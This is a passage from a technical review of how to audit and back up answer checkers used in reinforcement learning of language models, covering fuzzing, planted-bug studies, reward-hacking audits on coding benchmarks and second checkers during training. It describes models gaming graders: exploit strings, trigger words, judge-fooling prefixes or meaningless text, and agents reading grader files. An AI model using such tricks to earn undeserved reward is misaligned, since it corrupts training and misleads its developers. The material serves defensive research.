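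Fuzzing means generating test outputs automatically, either from scratch or by altering existing ones. For the Countdown example, a program could try every string of up to seven characters made from the three digits, the four operators, brackets and a decimal point. There are about 11 million such strings, and checking them all at 100,000 per second would take under two minutes. Oumi's Countdown function, as described earlier, would accept one of them, `2//.3*4`. In Python, `//` means division rounded down, so `2//.3` is 6 and the whole expression equals 24. It passes the function's digit check because its only digits are a 2, a 3 and a 4. Someone who already knew about the problems with powers and decimal points could still miss this combination.

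The fuzzer also needs a way to tell which of the accepted strings are wrong. Differential testing does this by running two checkers on the same outputs and listing where they disagree. The strict Countdown grammar rejects `2//.3*4`, so this answer would appear on the list without anyone labeling 11 million strings. As with two solvers, this method misses mistakes that both checkers make.

Someone still has to decide which checker is right in each disagreement, which could take a lot of work if an AI model wrote the second checker. *Veritas* is mainly about generating checkers automatically, and its checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Many disagreements with such a checker would arise because it wrongly rejected a correct solution.

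Developers can also test the test suite by deleting one rule from a working checker and rerunning the tests. At least one test should fail. If deleting the number check from a Countdown checker causes no failure, the suite has no test for an answer that reaches the target without using the supplied numbers, such as `24` when the target is 24.

### Ray's planted bugs

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tried fuzzing and differential testing on checkers with deliberate bugs. Ray wrote buggy and strict checkers for simple arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program. A fuzzer then produced answers with typical faults, such as a correct number in the working followed by a wrong final answer. The table shows averages over ten random seeds.

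| Task | Wrong answers per seed | Accepted by the buggy checker | Accepted by the strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray designed the wrong answers to target the planted bugs, so these rates don't estimate how often a checker would accept a real model's mistakes. Adding the fixes one at a time is more informative because it shows which errors each fix stops. The sequence for arithmetic was as follows.

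| Checker | Wrong answers accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Looks for the first number in the response | 100 |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Also reads numbers strictly | 0 |

The contradiction check removed nothing, but it may still be useful. The marker requirement may already have stopped the contradictory answers, and the contradiction check might have caught them if the fixes had been added in another order. A fairer test would remove each fix in turn from the finished checker. For tool calls, all five fixes helped. Checking argument values helped most, reducing accepted errors from 374 to 187 out of 500.

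Ray also replayed 100 arithmetic answers, 60 of them wrong, on math-verify, one of the libraries in Xin's audit. Math-verify accepted all 40 correct answers and ten of the wrong ones. Those ten gave the right value in a sentence but lacked the marked final answer that Ray's contract requires. This is more a mismatch between two answer contracts than a bug in math-verify, but a developer who relied on the marker would still reward wrong outputs.

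A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted the same 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Ray presents its lower acceptance rate as a drawback of strictness, but on these cases the only additional answers it rejected were the ten false positives. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so its coverage was zero.

Ray's search drew from a fixed pool of answer templates and used only the reward as feedback. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. It never found one against the strict checkers. How quickly the search succeeds depends heavily on the pool. If three-quarters of the templates are exploits, two random draws have about a 94% chance of including one.

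A more basic limit of the study is that Ray planted the bugs, wrote the strict checkers used as the reference, and trained no language model. The results are good evidence that fuzzing catches the kinds of bug its user has in mind, but they don't show how many unknown bugs it would find in a released puzzle library.

### Counterexamples that count only if they run

Many of the counterexamples a language model proposes after reading a checker's code are wrong, so someone has to run them. The table shows the outcome of the reports from the *Veritas* audit of Agents' Last Exam, whose 82 checkers total about 43,000 lines of code.

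| Stage | Suspected defects remaining |
|---|---|
| A model reports a defect | 723 |
| The code it cites exists | 715 |
| A second model fails to refute the report | 158 |
| The auditors run a counterexample | 70 |
| The counterexample scores as predicted | 36 |

Of the 34 counterexamples that didn't lead to a confirmed defect, 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself failed to get full marks in the auditors' setup. Two clearly failed, and one didn't run. Execution gave a clear answer in 38 cases, and the reports were right in 36 of them. The second model treated any doubt as a refutation, so it may have discarded real defects as well as false alarms.

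Most of the 158 surviving reports described checkers that were too lenient. One checker compared a few totals without checking individual records. Another searched an analysis script for certain patterns, which unused code could satisfy. Like the value-only Countdown checker, both test for a property that wrong answers can also have.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a patch to a program earns a reward if it passes the task's tests. The model tried to write patches that would pass without solving the problem, and Rajan reported success on 14 tasks (28.6%) in the June 2026 version of the paper. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the official fix, both as text and by running the two on the same inputs. On three of the tasks, the supposed exploit was the official fix,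 so the November version reports 11 tasks (22.4%).

The result also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on an average of 57.8% of the same tasks over three runs. Both models had seen the first 30 lines of the official fix, labelled as the solution to avoid. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the official fix. An audit may therefore find no exploits only because the attacker was weak.

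Repairs need the same scrutiny. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the exploits, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected the official fix. A second model judged whether the new tests blocked the exploits, and 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by execution were wrong. In one run it reported that seven tasks were repaired, but only one was. Rajan's own software also failed silently in some runs, where 19 of the 20 exploits it was trying to block were not the ones the audit had confirmed.

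After each fix to a puzzle checker, the developer can take the equivalent precaution of rerunning the exploit, which should now score 0, and the reference answer, which should still score 1.

### Spoiling correct answers

An AI agent trying to cheat a grader can miss faults that a simpler method finds. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task to get an undeserved pass on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks. The agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then took the correct outputs of 40 tasks and made 780 corrupted versions, for example by scaling the numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs. The agent had finished four of those five tasks without getting an undeserved pass.

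One of the five graders checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so it passed tables in which other results were missing. An attacker would save little work by exploiting this, since it would still have to produce a nearly correct table. But a model that makes unintentional mistakes could earn a reward for such a table, and training would then reinforce the mistakes.

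Spoiling puzzle answers is easy to automate, since a program can change one cell of a Sudoku solution, drop one mine from a Minesweeper answer or swap two points in a route. But some altered answers will still be correct. When *Veritas* applied similar changes to reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133, but a manual review found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement. For a small puzzle, a brute-force solver can usually check whether the altered answer is still correct, without manual review.

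### Auditing what the trained model writes

Tests written in advance depend on somebody anticipating the mistake. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Gaia2* that this applies to their checker for AI agents that use simulated phone apps. They tested the checker by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should either keep them correct or make them wrong, and confirming that the verdicts matched. But when they trained an agent against an early version of the checker, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code. This caused the language model judging the messages to pass ones that contained no useful information. Adding a general check on writing style stopped this.

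Froger and colleagues also hand-labelled 450 action sequences from agents running various models, and the checker agreed with 98% of the labels. High agreement on ordinary outputs is little evidence that it will be accurate on outputs from a model that training has pushed towards the checker's weak points. This is another reason to repeat the sampling during training.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI agents to work in teams, describes an audit of this kind across 147 training environments. Every one to three days, the auditors examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They looked for high crash rates, signs that agents had read the grader's files, and impossible results such as two final scores in one session. They also examined the three best sessions in each environment and any unusually common score. In one task, 53 of 225 sessions had the same score. A program that printed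 "error" for every input earned that score, which was 75% of the best honest result.

The audits led to 305 fixes in the code of 114 environments, although the team had audited the environments before training. Many kinds of fault first appeared in the agents' outputs, not in code review. The fixes caused some new problems, such as blocking honest work, so the auditors had to check the fixes' effects on later sessions.

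If a puzzle's rewards are only 0 or 1, scores can't reveal such clusters, so a developer can instead count which rewarded answers recur across unrelated instances. In Countdown, copying the target gives a different answer each time, so the count should ignore the particular numbers. `24` and `31` then both count as "a single number", which should never be a common form of correct answer.

A reported exploit may also survive a narrow fix. In one *Avalon-M1* task, agents had to write a compiler, and the checker renamed variables in the test programs to catch stored answers. One agent's table of stored answers ignored variable names, so it still matched all 518 altered programs. Changing the programs' structure but not their meaning raised its failure rate to 98.6%. *Avalon-M1* recommends generating new programs for each test, which a puzzle generator can do easily.

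Human review of a sample gives a rough estimate of a checker's error rate. In the audit from *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, the reviewer agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections, and traced none of the disputed decisions to faulty checker code. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong acceptances could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 7%.

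Rajan examined a larger set of 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for a released coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix on a case that the task described. A language model judged only 6.9% to be wrong fixes, since many of the differences were harmless, but no person checked those judgements.

### Training a small policy as a test

A developer can also run a small training experiment to see what the checker rewards. Ray's version uses a list of weighted answer templates instead of a language model, and training raises the weights of templates that earn a reward. With the buggy arithmetic checker, the average reward reached 0.972, but the strict checker accepted only 16.9% of the answers. When the strict checker supplied the reward, both figures were 90.6%. The program can't produce an exploit outside the supplied templates, so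 this test shows only which of them training would favour.

A small language model can produce answers that nobody supplied. Arunkumar and colleagues completed their original 15 training runs in about 30 hours on one laptop. Their exact checker showed when the reward diverged from the true score. A developer without an exact checker would need to review samples of the rewarded outputs.

They also tested whether an audit without any model could predict the outcome. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. If answers are simply right or wrong and the checker returns 0 or 1, this equals

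(FPR + FNR) / 2 = (1 − J) / 2

Selection error therefore has the same weakness as J in a puzzle task. In the earlier Countdown example, where one in eight wrong answers copies the target, selection error is only 1/16.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore also looked at whether a checker tended to score explanations too high or too low. For the same selection error, checkers that scored too high did more harm, because the model could learn whatever they overrated. The audit correctly indicated that a language model judge would do little harm, although the researchers had informally expected the trained model to exploit it. The model trained with this judge had a true score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 with the exact checker. The researchers fitted the numerical relationship after the first set of runs, and only its general direction held up in later runs.

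A small policy's failure to exploit a checker is weak evidence that the checker is safe, because a more capable model may find exploits that the small one never tries. Sonnet 4, for example, missed many of the exploits that Sonnet 5.5 found.

### What carries over to puzzles, and the cost

The percentages from coding and agent tasks don't apply to puzzle libraries. Each SWE-bench task has its own tests, so Rajan's 22.4% is a share of separate test suites. A puzzle generator usually has one checker for all its instances, so a single audit covers every instance.

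The most common exploitable fault in *Avalon-M1* was leaking the reference answer, which affected 60 environments. The leak was often through error messages or other feedback. This fault is less relevant when a model reads one puzzle and writes one answer, because the answer can leak only through the prompt. Loose tolerances, unchecked parts of an answer and rewards for constant answers can occur in any kind of task.

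The audit methods should work at least as well on puzzles, because a brute-force solver can often decide whether an accepted answer is wrong. Checkers also usually run quickly. The mathematical checkers in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* took a median of 132 milliseconds per call. At that rate, checking 100,000 fuzzed answers one at a time would take less than four hours, and a Countdown checker is much faster.

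The table shows some reported costs.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ray's search for an exploit in a fixed pool | At most 4 queries |
| Rajan's first attack on 50 coding tasks | $1.43 in model calls |
| Rajan's repeated attacks and executed comparisons | $14.36 in model calls |
| Rajan's tests of 873 patches used in training | $45.88 in model calls |
| Arunkumar and colleagues' 15 original training runs | About 30 hours on one laptop |
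| Maintainers' repair of SWE-bench Pro, as Rajan reports it | 404 hours of engineers' time |

Labour is by far the largest expense. The SWE-bench Pro maintainers repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks, averaging about 50 minutes each. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and still found exploits in 23. At the maintainers' rate, confirming and fixing faults in 100 faulty puzzle checkers would take about two working weeks. Puzzle checkers are usually shorter than coding test suites, so the work may go faster, but no study has measured it.

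## Adding a second, slower checker during training

An audit before training can test only the answers that people, fuzzers and existing models write. Training changes the model, which may start to write answers that nobody tested. A slower, more accurate checker can catch some of the fast checker's errors on these answers. If it is too slow to score every output, developers can run it on a random sample, on the outputs the fast checker rejects, or on every output in some training steps.

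### Why new errors appear

Training can make a rare false positive common, and false negatives can also increase as a model improves. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that a rule-based mathematics checker recognised about 92% of the correct answers from two strong reasoning models, a smaller share than for weaker models. The strong models solved more complex problems, and the rules missed some of their answers.

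Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They caution that this evidence does not come from reinforcement learning. They treat it as a hypothesis that checkers with a reference answer become less accurate during training.

### Measuring drift on a sample

The simplest use of a slow checker is to measure how many accepted outputs are wrong. If a share q of them are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is

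(1 − q)ⁿ

For n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when q is about 1%. A developer who finds no false acceptances among 300 accepted outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The table shows how this limit changes with sample size and how often a sample would miss an error that affects one in a thousand accepted outputs.

| Accepted outputs checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% error |
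|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These limits assume that the slow checker is right and that the outputs are independent. Outputs for the same question often share an error, so a sample should include at most one output per question.

The limit also applies only to the model at the time of the sample. Suppose a trigger appears in 0.1% of accepted outputs, and its odds double every ten steps. A sample of 300 would probably miss it at first. After 50 steps it appears in about 3%, and a second sample of 300 would almost certainly find it. After 100 steps it appears in about half.

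Some errors spread too quickly for a check every 50 steps to catch them in time. When Egashira and colleagues trained models on a checker that accepted approximate sums, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Checking six accepted outputs at every step takes the same number of calls to the slower checker as checking 300 every 50 steps, and gives an earlier warning. Once 10% of accepted outputs are wrong, five steps of these checks have a 96% chance of including at least one wrong output.

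To measure drift, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint, generated answers with the current model and had GPT-4o judge them. They then compared GPT-4o's average score with the training reward. For one of their checkers, the two diverged sharply after about 450 steps. GPT-4o had agreed closely with two human annotators on 200 ordinary answers, but this is weaker evidence that it can accurately judge answers from a model that has learned to fool a judge.

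Comparing the checkers' average rewards can also hide errors. If the fast checker wrongly accepts 40 of 1,000 outputs and wrongly rejects another 40, both checkers give the same average reward. Developers should count the two kinds of disagreement separately and read the false acceptances, since features they share may show what triggers the error.

### Re-examining rejections

A rule-based checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer may still reject many correct ones. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that such a checker had rejected in a large mathematics dataset. Two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake.

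These rejections waste training questions. Early in one training run, the rule checker found no correct output for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language models. For the 15% of questions where only the language models found a correct output, every output earned 0, so GRPO got no training signal.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise such answers. It runs only when the rule checker rejects an output, and it can overturn the rejection. The table shows how much adding TinyV changed final accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the rule checker alone.

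| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

The second checker added only 6% to training time. But much of the average gain comes from the HardVerify-Math benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to verify. They also chose training questions on which the rule checker had wrongly rejected correct answers. A puzzle task with a clear answer format would have fewer such rejections to correct.

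Huang and colleagues used the same design with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the second checker. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.1% with rules alone to 58.3%. When GPT-4o marked the benchmark answers instead of a rule-based checker, the gain was 2.0 points. Gupta and Joshi give later figures for this design, a gain of 2.3 points with 25.7% more training time.

A second checker that re-examines only the fast checker's rejections can add acceptances but can't remove false positives. For example, it never sees a Countdown answer that just copies the target, because the fast checker has already accepted it. The second checker also adds its own false positives. Suppose the fast checker accepts no wrong answers and rejects 14% of correct ones, and the second checker accepts half of those rejected correct answers but also 5% of wrong ones. J, the difference between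 the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, rises only from 0.86 to 0.88, and there are now false positives that the model might learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues didn't report TinyV's false positive rate.

If the fast checker is too lenient, the second one should re-examine acceptances instead, so that an answer earns a reward only when both accept it. This matters most for training methods that give extra weight to rare successes. Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, point out that one such method, MaxRL, gives the greatest possible weight to a single false acceptance on a hard question. If the checkers accept wrong answers at rates p and q, and their errors are independent, both accept a wrong answer at the rate pq, which is 1% when each rate is 10%. But if both checkers accept the same trigger, the second doesn't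 protect against it.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues tried to improve their second checker by fine-tuning it to judge answers. The table compares the fine-tuned checker with the original model and two other judges. Considering only answers that the rules had rejected, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that were accepted. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted wrong answers containing an adversarial prefix (such as a claim that the answer is correct) or meaningless text.

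| Judge | Precision | Recall | Fooled by a prefix | Fooled by meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned version | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning improved the judge's precision and recall, but the fine-tuned judge was the one whose rewards diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 steps. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as `{`, or with long meaningless text, and its accuracy then collapsed. The rule checker would have given these answers 0, so the loophole came from adding the second checker.

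The attack tests did not reliably predict this outcome either. The fine-tuned judge was harder to fool with meaningless text than the original, yet the model being trained used meaningless text to exploit it. Greater accuracy also did not bring better training results, since the run with general-verifier reached 57.8%, slightly below the 58.3% with the original model.

xVerify-3B was among the most accurate judges and resisted nearly all the attacks, so higher accuracy doesn't always make a judge easier to fool. xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, while the other three write out their reasoning first, which may give misleading text more chances to influence them.

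Judges that grade each step of a model's reasoning can fail in the same way. *Reward Under Attack* reports that a model trained on such grades earned nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of its mathematics right. For a puzzle, a slow program that checks answers exactly against the rules is therefore a safer second checker than a language model.

### Replacing the fast checker on some steps

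Egashira and colleagues tested training with a correct verifier scoring every output on some steps and a faulty one on the others. They used the decimal-sum task, with the same planted errors as in their main experiments.

Using the correct verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to keep accuracy from stalling, although it rose more slowly. This worked for both the approximate answers and the trigger word "Certainly". With "python", the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the correct verifier every second step.

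In most cases the model kept using the trigger, and the faulty verifier still ended up accepting almost every wrong answer. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both verifiers. Once every output contains the trigger, the model learns only on the steps with the correct verifier. This also explains the delay, because a 500-step run that uses the correct verifier on every tenth step uses it only 50 times.

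Each step in these experiments had 256 outputs, so running the slow checker on every output in a 500-step run would take 128,000 checks. Running it on one step in ten takes 12,800, and on one step in two takes 64,000. The one-in-two rate prevented collapse but saved only half of the slow checks.

Spot checks spread across all steps might work better. If a slow checker overrules a random half of false acceptances, the trigger earns a reward only half the time. That matches the earlier experiment in which the models didn't exploit "python" at 50% reliability. Checking only a fifth of accepted outputs would match the 80% case, in which training was much slower. The slow checker also wouldn't need to run on rejected outputs. Egashira and colleagues didn't test spot checks as a defence, so this is an inference from their results.

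### Corrections for known error rates

Another approach leaves the fast checker's verdicts alone and adjusts the rewards for its average error rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − FPR) / J

Suppose the false positive rate (FPR) is 20% and the false negative rate is 10%, so J is 0.7. An accepted output then gets a reward of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a rejected output gets −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29. Correct outputs, which the checker accepts 90% of the time, average a reward of 1, and wrong outputs average 0. A perfect checker would give the same averages.

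Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

They estimated the error rates once, before training, on 20% of the dataset. They made wrong answers for this test by altering correct ones, for example by changing numbers. With language models as the checkers, the correction raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 6.7 points, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, it added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

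In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a similar correction and another that needs only the false negative rate. A small language model estimates that rate during training by rechecking some of the rejections (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). When the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, this correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

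These corrections can't fix an exploitable error, because they treat all accepted outputs alike. In the example above, a copied Countdown target and a real solution would both get 1.14. If the correction uses one pair of rates for every question and leaves out GRPO's division, it only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but doesn't change which outputs training favours.

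The estimated rates also become outdated as the model learns. One checker used by El Mansouri and colleagues had an estimated FPR of 2%. If a model found a trigger that this checker always accepted, the true rate could approach 100% while the correction still used 2%. Updating the estimate wouldn't help for long, because the formula divides by J, which is zero when the checker accepts everything. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either group's corrections against an exploitable false positive.

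### When a procedural task needs a second checker

Most puzzle tasks don't need a second checker for training, because an exact checker is fast enough to score every output. The correct verifier for decimal sums only has to compare two numbers. Even the symbolic mathematics checkers that took a median of 132 milliseconds per call would score 256 outputs in about 34 seconds on one processor core, or about two seconds on 16.

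In other tasks, much of the slow work depends on the puzzle and not on the model's answer, so the generator can do it once and store the result. For example, a solver may take ten minutes to find the length of the shortest plan. Once that length is stored, the verifier only needs to check that the model's plan is legal and has that length.

A slow checker is more useful when testing each answer takes a lot of computation, as when a model writes a program or a general rule that should work on thousands of new cases. It also helps when the answers are free text, or when nobody has carefully reviewed the fast checker. In all these cases, running the slow checker on a small random sample of accepted outputs is a sensible minimum, because it takes little extra work and can reveal errors that don't show up in the training reward.

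If the sample reveals a repeatable false positive, stopping to repair the fast checker is usually better than alternating it with the slow one. One repair covers every instance the generator can produce, while alternation requires slow checks for the rest of training and may leave the trigger in place. A steady error rate is less urgent. In Zhang's experiment, false positives did not become more common during training and had little measurable effect on held-out accuracy.

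After the repair, the developer should resume from a checkpoint saved before the error spread. In the "python" runs, the Qwen model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct. Even with a perfect verifier, about 98% of its groups of four answers would contain no correct answer, and the model would learn nothing from them.
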